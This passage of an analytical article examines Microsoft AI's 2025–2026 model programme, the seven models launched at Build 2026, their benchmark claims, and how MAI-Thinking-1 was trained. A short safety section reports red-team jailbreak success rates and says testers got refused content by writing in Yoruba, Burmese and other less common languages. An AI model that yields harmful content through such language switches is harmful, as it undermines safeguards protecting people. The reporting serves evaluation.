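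Suleyman also accepted that these limits could make Microsoft's AI less capable. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the company would put human control ahead of maximum capability. Suleyman went further the next month, promising in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025) not to continue developing a system "that has the potential to run away from us".

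It is unclear when that promise would apply, because the essay sets no measurable limit on autonomy and gives no test for a system that might escape control. It also acknowledges that less careful developers might move faster, which would put pressure on Microsoft to relax any limits it set. The emphasis on single fields is hard to reconcile with the lab's main task, since a language model must be good at many things to replace OpenAI's in Copilot. By April 2026, according to a summary of The Verge's *Microsoft's new 'superintelligence' game plan is all about business*, Suleyman was describing superintelligence mainly in terms of the value of products to companies. Humanist superintelligence is best understood as a statement of intent about control that has so far had little effect on which models MAI builds.

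### Suleyman gives up Copilot

On 17 March 2026 Nadella took the Copilot products away from Suleyman and left him in charge of models. Jacob Andreou, a former Snap executive who had worked under Suleyman, took over the consumer Copilot and the business version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, which had 15 million paying users according to GeekWire. Both men now reported to Nadella.

Nadella and Suleyman presented the change as a commitment to the lab in *Announcing Copilot leadership update*. Suleyman wrote that it would let him deliver "world class models for Microsoft over the next 5 years", and that the company had settled its long-term plan for computing power. Both expected the models to lower the cost of running Microsoft's AI products. The Verge reported that Suleyman had been preparing for the move for nine months, which would mean since the summer of 2025.

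The change may have been a demotion, since Suleyman lost the products he had come to Microsoft to run, and a memo meant for publication would be unlikely to say so. But Suleyman, who reported directly to Nadella, could now work full-time on training large models instead of dividing his attention between that, Bing and Copilot. The hiring that followed suggests that Microsoft was serious about training them.

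### Researchers from the Allen Institute

A week after the reorganisation, GeekWire reported that Microsoft was hiring Ali Farhadi, who had just stepped down as chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ai2 is a Seattle nonprofit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014. Microsoft also hired Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led Ai2's OLMo language models; Ranjay Krishna, who led its Molmo models for text and images; and Sophie Lebrecht, its former chief operating officer. GeekWire found that at least ten people had moved from Ai2 to Microsoft by May, including the core of the OLMo team.

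Ai2 is unusual in releasing a model's training data, code and evaluation tools as well as its weights, so that outsiders can check how the model was made and train it again. Researchers who work this way have to record which data they used and what each change did to the results. Ai2's researchers had also learned to train models efficiently, because the institute had much less money than the commercial labs.

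This experience also suited Microsoft's legal position. The Ai2 group's methods were already published, so Microsoft could use them without OpenAI's technology, avoiding the computing thresholds that the October agreement attached to it.

The group lacked experience with the largest models. Bill Hilf, who chairs Ai2's board, said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that Farhadi wanted to work at that scale. Ai2's funding was also becoming scarcer. Its main funder, a $3.1 billion foundation created under Allen's instructions, was moving from annual support to funding individual proposals, and people familiar with the matter expected it to favour applications over new foundation models.

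The newcomers joined Microsoft at most about ten weeks before Build, too late to have shaped all of the lab's work for the event. Microsoft said they worked on the team's core mission and on post-training, the stages that turn a base model into a usable one. By late August, Farhadi was leading the Superintelligence team, according to *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026).

### Chips for OpenAI and chips for MAI

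MAI moved to newer hardware after its first models. When Suleyman announced the Superintelligence team in November 2025, he said the lab's cluster of GB200s was "now operational". A GB200 combines two of Nvidia's Blackwell graphics processors, the generation after the H100, with one conventional processor (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Suleyman declined to tell Goldman and Kahn how many chips the team had.

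Microsoft as a whole had enough chips, but MAI was short of them, largely because Microsoft chose to give OpenAI the biggest machines. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centres, estimated that Microsoft's training site in Arizona held about 130,000 graphics processors across four buildings, almost nine times as many as MAI had used for MAI-1-preview. Microsoft was also building much larger sites, called Fairwater, for OpenAI.

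In February 2026, Suleyman told the Financial Times that Microsoft needed its own models at the "absolute frontier", with "gigawatt-scale compute", according to OODA Loop's *Mustafa Suleyman plots AI ‘self-sufficiency’ as Microsoft loosens OpenAI ties*. A gigawatt is more than 50 times the roughly 19 megawatts that SemiAnalysis attributes to the halls OpenAI used at Microsoft's earlier Iowa site, where it trained GPT-3.5.

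### How soon could Microsoft catch up?

In April 2026 MAI released a speech transcription model, MAI-Transcribe-1, and began renting it to developers alongside MAI-Voice-1 and a second image generator through Foundry, Microsoft's cloud service for AI models, according to *Announcing 3 new world class MAI models, available in Foundry*. But MAI was still well behind in text. OODA Loop's *Microsoft launches ‘mid-class’ AI model as compute limits bite* noted that it had not yet released a language model that could compete in coding or writing.

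Suleyman blamed a lack of computing power. Telecomlive's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman* quotes him telling the Financial Times, "We are not able to build models in the very largest scale yet." He expected to have enough computing power later in 2026. Until then, MAI would compete in the "mid-class range", which he called "optimal" for balancing cost and quality. That may be true, since a medium-sized model is cheaper to run in Copilot, but MAI could not yet have built the largest models anyway.

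His forecasts became more ambitious over these months. In November 2025 he told Goldman and Kahn that Microsoft would need several years to get fully on the path to the frontier. By April he had a target date for text, images and audio: "Certainly by 2027, the objective is to really get to state-of-the-art," he said in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Aims to Create Large Cutting-Edge AI Models By 2027* (2026).

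At Build in June, Suleyman told Semafor that MAI had taken six months to match the state of the art of "just a few months ago". Six months is roughly the age of the Superintelligence team, but it doesn't count the more than two years that the people from Inflection had spent at Microsoft, or what they had learned from MAI-1-preview. In his Decoder interview the same month, he said that OpenAI still made "the best models in the world" and that its models were "powering the majority of what we do".

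## The seven models launched at Build on 2 June 2026

Two of the seven models that Suleyman presented at Build work with text. MAI-Thinking-1 was Microsoft AI's first reasoning model, and MAI-Code-1-Flash is a smaller model that writes code. The other five create images, transcribe speech or read text aloud. The transcript of his keynote, Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), has 14 footnotes, several of which narrow the claims he made on stage.

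| Model | What it does | Size | Headline result | Status on 2 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Reasons through problems in text, mathematics and code | 35 billion active parameters, about 1 trillion in total | 52.8 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, 97.0 per cent on AIME 2025 | Private preview |
| MAI-Code-1-Flash | Writes and edits code in GitHub Copilot | 5 billion active, 137 billion in total | 51.2 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro | In a product, for about 10 per cent of individual users |
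| MAI-Image-2.5 | Creates and edits images | Not given | Second in image editing on Arena | In PowerPoint and Foundry |
| MAI-Image-2.5 Flash | Does the same faster and more cheaply | Not given | Less than half the price per image token | In Foundry |
| MAI-Transcribe-1.5 | Turns speech into text in 43 languages | Not given | Lowest average error on the FLEURS test | In Foundry; Microsoft was adding it to Copilot and Teams |
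| MAI-Voice-2 | Turns text into speech in 15 languages | Not given | Listeners preferred it to its predecessor 72 per cent of the time | In Foundry |
| MAI-Voice-2-Flash | Does the same faster and more cheaply | Not given | None | Promised |

At launch, customers had to request access to the flagship, MAI-Thinking-1, through a form, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card*. The model was in public preview by 12 August, according to an update that day to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*.

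Suleyman said on stage that MAI-Code-1-Flash was arriving as "one of the default models" in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. According to the footnote, the initial rollout was to about 10 per cent of individual users, and VS Code might choose the model for people who leave model selection on automatic. GitHub (2026) listed only plans for individuals and students, so companies that buy Copilot for their programmers did not get the model that day.

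Microsoft gave conflicting accounts of whether MAI-Voice-2-Flash was available at Build. Its official post about the conference described the model as "now available", but Suleyman (2026), in *Building a hill-climbing machine*, listed it as "coming soon". Suleyman was right, because the public preview began only on 23 July, with Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Image-2.5-Pro and MAI-Voice-2-Flash* (2026). Microsoft AI had announced MAI-Image-2.5 on 26 May, a week before Build, in *MAI-Image-2.5 launches at No. 3 on Arena* (2026).

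On launch day, Microsoft's own text models had replaced almost none of OpenAI's technology in Copilot. Microsoft's AI lab was further along with images and speech, as it had been the previous autumn.

### Tuning the weights

Suleyman told developers that for the first time they would be able to "tune the weights directly". Tuning adjusts a model's weights using a customer's own examples, which can change its behaviour more deeply than instructions in a prompt. Developers would do this through outside companies as well as Foundry. He named OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, and Fireworks and Baseten, which run models for customers.

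The footnotes specify Baseten as the outside host for MAI-Thinking-1, and OpenRouter for the image, voice and transcription models. They list no model for Fireworks and no outside host for MAI-Code-1-Flash. Neither the keynote nor Suleyman's post offers the weights for download, so these were not open-weight models like DeepSeek's. Microsoft's own service for adapting the models, Frontier Tuning, was in private preview.

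### Two coding scores, two harnesses

Suleyman's main evidence for both text models was their results on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of 731 tasks from open-source software projects. In each task, the model receives a project's files and a description of a bug to fix or a feature to add. It must find and change the relevant code, often in several files. It succeeds if the changed program passes tests that the model has not seen.

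MAI-Thinking-1 solved 52.8 per cent of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 53.4 per cent, according to Microsoft AI's technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1*. (Anthropic's three main sizes of Claude model are Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from smallest to largest.) The gap is about four tasks, so Microsoft had good grounds to say that its model "matches" Opus 4.6 on this test. But Opus 4.6 scored lowest of the five competitors whose scores the report gives. The other four scored between 55 and 59 per cent. On the report's two other tests of this kind, Opus 4.6 led MAI-Thinking-1 by 7 and 19 points.

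A coding score also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model tools and files and runs it through the task. Microsoft AI tested MAI-Thinking-1 in a very simple one. The model writes a command or a text edit, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the conversation, and the cycle repeats until the model stops, has used 256,000 tokens or has taken 1,000 steps. The competing models' scores come from their developers, who chose their own harnesses. Microsoft's simple harness may have lowered MAI-Thinking-1's score by a few points.

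MAI-Code-1-Flash's score of 51.2 per cent doesn't show that it programs almost as well as MAI-Thinking-1, which has seven times as many active parameters. Microsoft AI tested MAI-Code-1-Flash in a different harness, the one GitHub Copilot uses in production. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Code-1-Flash* explains that the company had also trained the model in that harness.

Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 35.2 per cent in the same Copilot harness, 16 points lower. The comparison is useful for choosing a model to use in Copilot, but less so for judging which model programs better elsewhere, because only Microsoft's model had been trained with these tools. Microsoft AI also found that its model used up to 60 per cent fewer tokens than Haiku on SWE-Bench Verified, an older and easier related test. That figure is a best case, but using fewer tokens does make answers quicker and cheaper.

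Haiku 4.5 may have been an easy model to beat. A commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, pointed out that Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had a published score of 49.5 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro. The Qwen model has about a quarter as many parameters as MAI-Code-1-Flash. The harnesses probably differed here too, so the two-point gap between these two models means little.

Suleyman said on stage that MAI-Code-1-Flash had "just 5B parameters", but that figure counts only active parameters. Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1 Flash Model Card* gives a total of 137 billion. Microsoft AI's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card*, which covers a later security model built on MAI-Code-1-Flash, gives both numbers.

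The lab also wrote 186 trick questions to check whether the coding model reasons or only recognises familiar problems. Some alter a well-known puzzle so that the usual answer is wrong, and others have no solution. The model scored 85.8 per cent overall, ahead of Haiku 4.5. It correctly answered fewer than half of the "Einstellung" questions, which test whether a solver sticks with a familiar method when there is a better one.

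### Mathematics and the full comparison

AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a competition for strong high-school students. The two papers set each year have 30 questions in total, and every answer is a whole number, which makes marking easy. MAI-Thinking-1 averaged 97.0 per cent on the 2025 papers, or about 29 questions out of 30. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95.6 per cent, less than half a question lower.

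Suleyman called AIME 2025 "the key measure" of the model's general reasoning, but by June 2026 it barely distinguished good models. Its questions and answers had also been online since February 2025, and the model's training data ends in July 2025, according to the model card. The 2026 papers are a better test because they came out after then. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 94.5 per cent on them, so memorised answers probably explain little of its AIME 2025 score.

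For its published scores, Microsoft AI let the model write up to 256,000 tokens per question. With a limit of 128,000, its AIME 2025 score fell to 95.0 per cent. Microsoft's Foundry listing, *MAI-Thinking-1*, gives an output limit of 64,000 tokens, so Foundry customers may not be able to reproduce the published scores. Another Microsoft page gives an AIME 2025 score of 95.9 per cent, which matches neither figure in the technical report.

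Suleyman said the model had reached its results "without specifically targeting any of these benchmarks". But Microsoft AI tracked its scores on AIME 2025 and SWE-Bench Verified during reinforcement learning. Researchers tend to keep changes that raise a score they are tracking, which can improve results even without training the model on the benchmark questions.

The technical report compares MAI-Thinking-1 with seven other models. Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 and the two DeepSeek models come from Chinese labs. Besides AIME, the tests are:

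- HMMT, a harder mathematics contest run by students at Harvard and MIT
- GPQA Diamond, 198 multiple-choice science questions at graduate level
- LiveCodeBench v6, 1,055 short problems from programming competitions
- Terminal-Bench 2.0, 89 jobs for an agent that works by typing commands into a computer
- SWE-Bench Verified, 500 bugs and other reported issues in Python projects

All scores are percentages, and a dash means that the developer had published none.

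| Model | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT, February 2026 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench v6 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-Bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 97.0 | 94.5 | 84.9 | 84.2 | 87.7 | 46.0 | 73.5 | 52.8 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 95.6 | – | – | 89.9 | – | 59.1 | 79.6 | – |
| Opus 4.6 | 99.8 | – | – | 91.3 | – | 65.4 | 80.8 | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | – | – | 92.8 | – | 75.1 | – | 57.7 |
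| Kimi K2.6 | – | 96.4 | 92.7 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 66.7 | 80.2 | 58.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93.1 | – | – | 82.4 | 83.3 | 46.4 | 73.1 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 | – | – | 95.2 | 90.1 | 93.5 | 67.9 | 80.6 | 55.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | – | 95.3 | 82.6 | 86.2 | – | 69.0 | – | 58.4 |

MAI-Thinking-1 does not have the top score in any of the eight columns, and Microsoft AI concedes that "it does not lead the field". Its worst result was on Terminal-Bench, where it came last, 29 points behind GPT-5.4, even though the lab ignored the test's time limits. Microsoft AI's explanation, that it had not trained the model on tasks of this kind, is fair, but customers who want an agent to operate a computer will care more about the result.

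The Decoder's *Build 2026* judged MAI-Thinking-1 to be roughly level with DeepSeek V3.2, released in December 2025. The scores in the table support this. Of the five tests with scores for both models, MAI-Thinking-1 led on four, by 0.4 to 4.4 points, and trailed on Terminal-Bench by 0.4. The Decoder relied on Microsoft's published numbers and ran no tests itself. Outsiders could do little more while the model was in private preview.

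Microsoft's claim that MAI-Thinking-1 is "among the strongest models in its weight class" is harder to accept. Kimi K2.6 beat it on all seven tests they share, including by almost 21 points on Terminal-Bench. The first Kimi K2 model had about 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion were active, almost the same as MAI-Thinking-1. If K2.6 kept that design, it is no larger than Microsoft's model.

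Microsoft AI itself also ran Sonnet 4.6 on 14 further tests, with Sonnet's reasoning effort at maximum. MAI-Thinking-1 led on four, tied on three and trailed on seven. It led by 19 points on IFBench, which checks whether a model follows exact instructions about an answer's form, and by 7 on a test of how often a model completes code insecurely. Sonnet led by 3 to 6 points on tool use, tracing connections through long documents and both medical tests. The report's description of the two models as "comparable" is accurate, though Sonnet won more often.

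### The blind comparison with Claude

Benchmarks with fixed answers can't measure whether people find a response useful, so Microsoft AI hired Surge AI, which supplies human raters, to compare MAI-Thinking-1 with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The comparison used 1,276 tasks, all in English. Surge, the technical report and Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) all give this number.

Experts wrote some of the tasks, and the rest came from logs of the consumer version of Copilot. The tasks included factual questions, brainstorming, drafting and summarising. Microsoft AI removed logged requests that needed a coding environment, image generation or outside tools, so the comparison mostly covers ordinary chat.

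A rater saw two answers without knowing which model had written them. The rater first checked each answer for problems with following instructions, accuracy (using a search engine), conciseness, completeness and style, then gave an overall preference on a seven-point scale from −1.5 to 1.5. Microsoft AI does not say how many raters took part.

| | Against Sonnet 4.6 | Against Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
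| MAI-Thinking-1 won | 49 per cent | 43 per cent |
| Tie | 6 per cent | 5 per cent |
| MAI-Thinking-1 lost | 45 per cent | 52 per cent |
| Average preference | 0.07 ± 0.06 in favour | 0.07 ± 0.06 against |

Raters preferred the model to Sonnet 4.6, as Suleyman told the audience, but only slightly. Neighbouring points on the scale are 0.5 apart, so the average lead is about a seventh of one step. If ±0.06 is the usual 95 per cent margin of error, the lead is barely distinguishable from zero. The evidence is weaker still if only wins and losses are counted. With one verdict per task, a gap this large would occur by chance about 14 per cent of the time even if raters had no preference. "Parity", the word used on the Microsoft page with the different AIME score, is a better summary. Suleyman did not mention that the model lost to Opus 4.6 by the same average margin.

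The lead over Sonnet came from conciseness and style. On accuracy, completeness and following instructions, the two models were level within the margin of error. Microsoft AI had made this kind of preference "a core focus" of the model's later training. Shorter, better-written answers are an advantage in an assistant, but they don't make the model more knowledgeable.

### Safety tests

The lab also tried about 9,500 jailbreaks, prompts meant to trick a model into giving harmful answers. Simple one-step tricks worked on MAI-Thinking-1 4.4 per cent of the time, and combinations of tricks 17.6 per cent. When the attacker could adapt to the model's replies, the rate rose to 26.8 per cent. Opus 4.6 did slightly better on all three, with 3.0, 17.4 and 25.1 per cent. GPT-5.4 was worse on the first and third but better on the second. The competitors' results include safety filters that their developers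 run alongside the models, so Microsoft's model did well to get similar results.

Outside testers found that the model would provide content in Yoruba, Burmese and other less common languages that it reliably refused to provide in English. Microsoft AI added training data in those languages and closed much of the gap. Microsoft AI left out structured tests of dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The omission is surprising because the lab's leader had promised six months earlier to stop developing any system that might escape control, and such tests are one way to find out what a system can do.

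### Images and speech

MAI-Image-2.5 was the most competitive of the seven models. On Arena, the voting site formerly called LMArena, it ranked second for editing images and third for creating them from text, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI Image 2.5 launches at No. 2 for image editing on Arena*. Suleyman's description of it as "number 2 on the leaderboards" was therefore true only for editing. Its editing score of 1403 was 14 points above that of Google's Nano Banana 2, so it should win about 52 per cent of their contests. The Decoder's *Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.5 pulls even with Google's Nano Banana 2 on benchmarks* rated the two equal at creating images and placed both clearly behind OpenAI's Image-2. MAI's first image model had entered the same ranking in ninth place eight months earlier.

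PowerPoint already used the new model on launch day, and Microsoft was adding it to OneDrive, its file storage service. Developers paid $47 per million tokens of image output, or $19.50 for the Flash version.

Suleyman called MAI-Transcribe-1.5 "the best transcription model in the world". Transcription accuracy is usually measured by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Microsoft AI compared the model with only three competitors, from OpenAI, Google and the voice company ElevenLabs, on FLEURS, a public set of recordings in many languages. MAI-Transcribe-1.5 had the lowest average error rate across 43 languages and the lowest rate in 18 of them.

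The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it lower the same day. In the firm's *Microsoft has released MAI-Transcribe-1.5* (2026), it came third for accuracy with an error rate of 2.4 per cent, behind models from Alibaba (1.7 per cent) and ElevenLabs (2.2 per cent). It was the fastest of the ten most accurate models, transcribing speech about 276 times faster than real time, or an hour in 13 seconds, more than twice the speed of the next fastest. "Best" therefore holds for the combination of speed and accuracy, but not for accuracy alone. The model could not yet transcribe live speech or identify who was talking, both of which would be useful in Teams meetings. Microsoft AI said in *Introducing MAI-Transcribe-1.5* (2026) that it would add these features later.

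MAI-Voice-2 extended the lab's speech generator from English to 15 languages. In 2,222 listening tests across 11 languages, listeners preferred the model's speech 45.5 per cent of the time and a human recording 44 per cent, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Voice-2* (2026). The rest were ties. The model can also imitate a voice from a recording as short as five seconds. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Voice-2 Model Card* (2026) says customers need Microsoft's approval and the speaker's recorded consent to use this feature. Microsoft AI reported that the Flash version, which followed in July, was twice as fast and 32 per cent cheaper.

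### Distance from the strongest models

The technical report compares MAI-Thinking-1 with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but neither was its developer's best model by the time of Build. Artificial Analysis ranks models on an index that combines ten benchmarks. A copy of its ranking from 31 May 2026, lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜*, lists Claude Opus 4.8 first with 61 points and GPT-5.5 just behind with 60. Microsoft used GPT-5.5 in the keynote as the comparison for an MAI model it had adapted to one customer's work.

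Kimi K2.6 scored 54 points in that ranking and beat MAI-Thinking-1 on every test they shared, so Microsoft's model would probably have scored lower, more than seven points behind the leader. This is only an estimate, because the index includes tests that the technical report does not, but it is consistent with the comparison to DeepSeek V3.2. Microsoft had trained a competent model of its own, about level with a good open-weight model from six months earlier, but it could not yet replace OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models for the hardest work.

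By 9 September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had overtaken June's leaders and were tied at the top of Artificial Analysis's index. Microsoft also replaced its own models quickly. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) set the coding model's removal from Copilot, in favour of version 1.1, for 10 September, 100 days after the launch.

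## How MAI-Thinking-1 was trained

On launch day, Microsoft AI published a long technical report that presents MAI-Thinking-1 as the first product of a "hill-climbing machine". Hill climbing is a search method that makes a small change to a solution, measures the result, keeps the change if it helps, and repeats. The lab applied this method to everything that goes into a model, from the choice of text to the safety tests. The process is worth more to Microsoft than any single model, because competitors overtake each model within months.

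In pre-training, the model learned to predict 30 trillion tokens of text. Mid-training added 3.55 trillion tokens of more carefully selected text in longer stretches. These two stages produced the base model, MAI-Base-1, and reinforcement learning then turned it into MAI-Thinking-1.

### The base model

MAI-Base-1 has 962 billion parameters and uses 34.7 billion of them for each token. Microsoft rounds these figures to 1 trillion and 35 billion. The model represents each token as a list of 6,656 numbers. Each of its 78 layers revises the list in turn, and the model converts the final version into a probability for every possible next token.

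A layer has two parts. The first, attention, brings in information from earlier in the text, so the numbers for "bank" can depend on whether the passage is about rivers or money. The second, a feed-forward network, processes each token separately.

Attention takes a lot of computation and memory in long texts if every token draws on all the tokens before it. Five of every six layers in MAI-Base-1 are therefore local, drawing on only the last 512 tokens, about a page. The sixth is global and covers the whole text. Google's open model Gemma 3 uses the same pattern. The reduction matters most when people use the model, because the chips must keep some data in memory for every earlier token that a layer can draw on. At the maximum length of about 262,000 tokens, 13 global and 65 local layers need about a sixth of the memory that 78 global layers would.

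The feed-forward networks alternate between small dense networks and sets of 512 experts, from which a router picks eight for each token. To reduce traffic between chips, the model compresses each token's list of numbers to 3,072 before sending it to the experts and expands it afterwards. The dimensions in the report imply that the experts hold about 942 billion of the 962 billion parameters, but each token uses only one in 64 of those, or about 15 billion. The remaining 20 billion active parameters are in the parts that every token passes through.

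### The training text

More than half of the pre-training text was code:

| Source | Share of training | Tokens used, trillions | Unique tokens, trillions | Average times seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 54.6% | 16.4 | 7.4 | 2.22 |
| Science, technology and engineering | 15.8% | 4.7 | 2.2 | 2.17 |
| Other web text | 14.9% | 4.5 | 8.1 | 0.55 |
| Mathematics | 5.4% | 1.6 | 0.3 | 5.28 |
| Other PDFs | 4.7% | 1.4 | 2.7 | 0.53 |
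| Books and journals | 3.1% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.65 |
| Other text in many languages | 1.6% | 0.5 | 8.1 | 0.06 |

Microsoft AI had far more general web text than it used, but good mathematics was scarce, so it trained the model on each mathematical text about five times on average. It capped each dataset at eight repetitions because a model trained on the same text too often memorises it instead of learning anything general.

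Microsoft started with about 1.2 trillion web pages from its own crawl. It filtered out policy violations, adult content and piracy, then removed duplicates, which left about 190 billion pages. A model scored the quality of the remaining general English pages, and Microsoft discarded the lowest 70 per cent. It added no text written by language models at this stage, and tried to remove any that its crawler had picked up.

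Mid-training drew on the same collection but raised the share of science and mathematics to 35 per cent. It also lengthened the passages, from about 16,000 tokens in pre-training to 65,000 and finally 262,000. It used the longest passages only for the last 150 billion tokens. In smaller experiments, the lab found that a model learned to use long texts within the first tenth of a long-passage phase, so there was little reason to use long passages throughout.

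Some of the training text is newer than the model card suggests. The card gives a cut-off of July 2025, but the cut-offs in the report range from June 2025 for GitHub code to March 2026 for books and journals. Students sat the 2026 AIME papers in February, so the books and journals could include them, but copies are more likely to appear on web pages, which were collected only up to September 2025. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union, mentions data collected as late as July 2026, a month after the launch. Either that date is a mistake or Microsoft trained the model further before opening the public preview in August.

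### How much computation it took

Microsoft AI doesn't give a total for the training computation, but a rule of thumb of 6 operations per active parameter per token gives an estimate. When the model makes a prediction, each active parameter takes part in two operations, a multiplication and an addition. To work out how each parameter contributed to the error, the software then carries the error backwards through the layers (two more operations per parameter) and calculates the adjustment to each parameter (another two).

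Pre-training and mid-training together come to 6 × 34.7 billion × 33.55 trillion, or about 7 × 10²⁴ operations. A dense model with 500 billion parameters, the size reported for MAI-1 in 2024, would have needed more than four times as many operations to train on 10 trillion tokens.

The hardware figures provide a check on the compute estimate. Microsoft AI used 8,192 Blackwell graphics processors in GB200 systems, each rated at 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and achieved about 20 per cent of that speed in useful arithmetic. At that rate, the 6.2 × 10²⁴ operations of pre-training alone would take 424 hours. The lab also reports that 90 per cent of the elapsed time was productive and that it lost 51 hours, which implies about 459 productive hours. The two results differ by 8 per cent. Some difference is expected because the 20 per cent figure is rounded and the rule of thumb omits some of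 the computation used for attention. Including the lost time, pre-training took about three weeks.

The estimate excludes experiments, earlier versions and reinforcement learning. The largest reinforcement learning job ran on 4,864 GB300 chips, a newer Nvidia generation. Of these, 4,096 were used only to generate the model's attempts at problems.

### The scaling ladder and efficiency gain

Microsoft AI tests design changes on a "scaling ladder", a series of models with the same design at increasing sizes, from 365 million to 35.6 billion active parameters. The lab trains models at several of these sizes with and without a change, and checks whether the benefit holds up as the models grow. It uses this method because a lab cannot train a trillion-parameter model to test every idea, and many changes that help a small model do little for a large one.

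Within an experiment, every model gets the same number of training tokens per active parameter. For most tests of the architecture, the ratio is 100 to 200, near the point where a given amount of training computation produces the best model. MAI-Base-1 got about 865. A larger model trained on less text could have reached the same quality with less training computation, but it would have cost more to run.

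To compare designs, the lab measures loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. It fits a curve to the results of the old design:

L = A·C^(−α) + E

Here *L* is the loss and *C* is the compute used in training. *E* is the loss that no amount of training would remove, since nobody can predict text perfectly. *A* sets how far the loss starts above *E*, and *α* sets how quickly it falls as compute increases. The efficiency gain of a new design is the compute the old design would need to reach the new design's loss, divided by the compute the new design used.

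Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old design's loss is L = C^(−0.1) + 1, where C is the amount of compute. With 100 units of compute, its loss is 1.631. A new design reaches 1.615 with the same compute. To match that, the old design would need C^(−0.1) to equal 0.615, so C would have to be 0.615^(−10), or about 129 units. The efficiency gain is therefore 129 ÷ 100 = 1.29. In this example, a 1 per cent drop in loss is equivalent to using 29 per cent more compute, so it is easy to underrate an improvement by looking only at the loss.

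The lab used this measure to decide where to put the experts. Many mixture-of-experts models have them in every layer. Microsoft AI compared that layout with its own alternating one, and counted cost first in operations and then in training time:

| Layout with experts in every layer | Efficiency gain by operations | Efficiency gain by time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 384 experts per token | 0.94 | 0.73 |
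| 7 of 384 experts, plus one that every token uses | 1.03 | 0.82 |

The better version of the usual layout was 3 per cent ahead when measured by operations, but the alternating layout took only 82 per cent as long to reach the same loss, and the lab kept it.

The decision was sensible for Microsoft but doesn't show that the alternating layout is better in general. Training time depends on how much effort engineers have put into the software for each design, which is why the lab usually counts operations instead, according to the report. Microsoft's software was probably better suited to the layout it already used. The lab also ran this comparison only on the four smallest rungs, up to 2.6 billion active parameters.

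The number of experts mattered more. With eight experts active, going from 256 to 512 produced an efficiency gain of 1.19, and 1,024 would have brought it to 1.35. The lab chose 512 as a compromise between quality and the difficulty of training and running the model. Such changes added up over several generations. The second version of the design, the first the lab trained on GB200s, would have needed 69 per cent more computation to match the final version's loss.

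### When small experiments mislead

The method failed at least once. For an earlier generation of models, the lab prepared two mixtures of training text, one with about 50 per cent code and one with much more science and mathematics. In small models, the science-heavy mixture gave better predictions on a scientific test. The lab then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mixture, using about 20 trillion tokens. The science-heavy model led at first, but the code-heavy model overtook it about halfway through, even on the scientific test.

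The researchers traced the likely cause to two good but repetitive sources, which made up 11.8 per cent of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3 per cent of the other. Larger models exhaust what they can learn from such text sooner than small ones do. By the same rule of thumb, training the two large models took about 5.5 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly four fifths as many as training MAI-Base-1. Afterwards the lab tested how each mixture performed as models grew, and found that the best candidate no longer changed with size.

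The model that hill climbing produces also depends on the score used to measure progress. To rank data mixtures, the lab combined nearly 40 tests into one score, with 50 per cent of the weight on code, 17.5 per cent each on science and mathematics, 10 per cent on general knowledge and 5 per cent on other languages. These weights suit a company that sells a coding assistant.

Microsoft AI compared the resulting base model, MAI-Base-1, with open base models by measuring how well each predicted the text in four private tests of code, science, mathematics and question answering. MAI-Base-1 beat DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2 on all four and lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.4 times as many active parameters. The comparison somewhat favours Microsoft, which had used these tests to develop its model. The finished Kimi K2.6 beat MAI-Thinking-1 on every benchmark they shared. If K2.6 was built on the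 Kimi K2 base model, these results suggest that Microsoft's weakness lay mainly in the later training.

### Learning to reason by trial and error

Many labs begin this later training by showing the base model worked reasoning from a stronger model. Microsoft AI instead started with a short prompt instructing the model to think before answering, and developed its reasoning through reinforcement learning.

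The method is a version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek published in 2024. The model first writes 16 attempts at a problem. If between 5 and 80 per cent succeed, it writes a full set of 128. The software then gives each attempt an "advantage", which is its reward minus the average reward of the set, divided by the standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) ÷ standard deviation

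If 32 of the 128 attempts are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so the lab discards problems that are much too easy or too hard.

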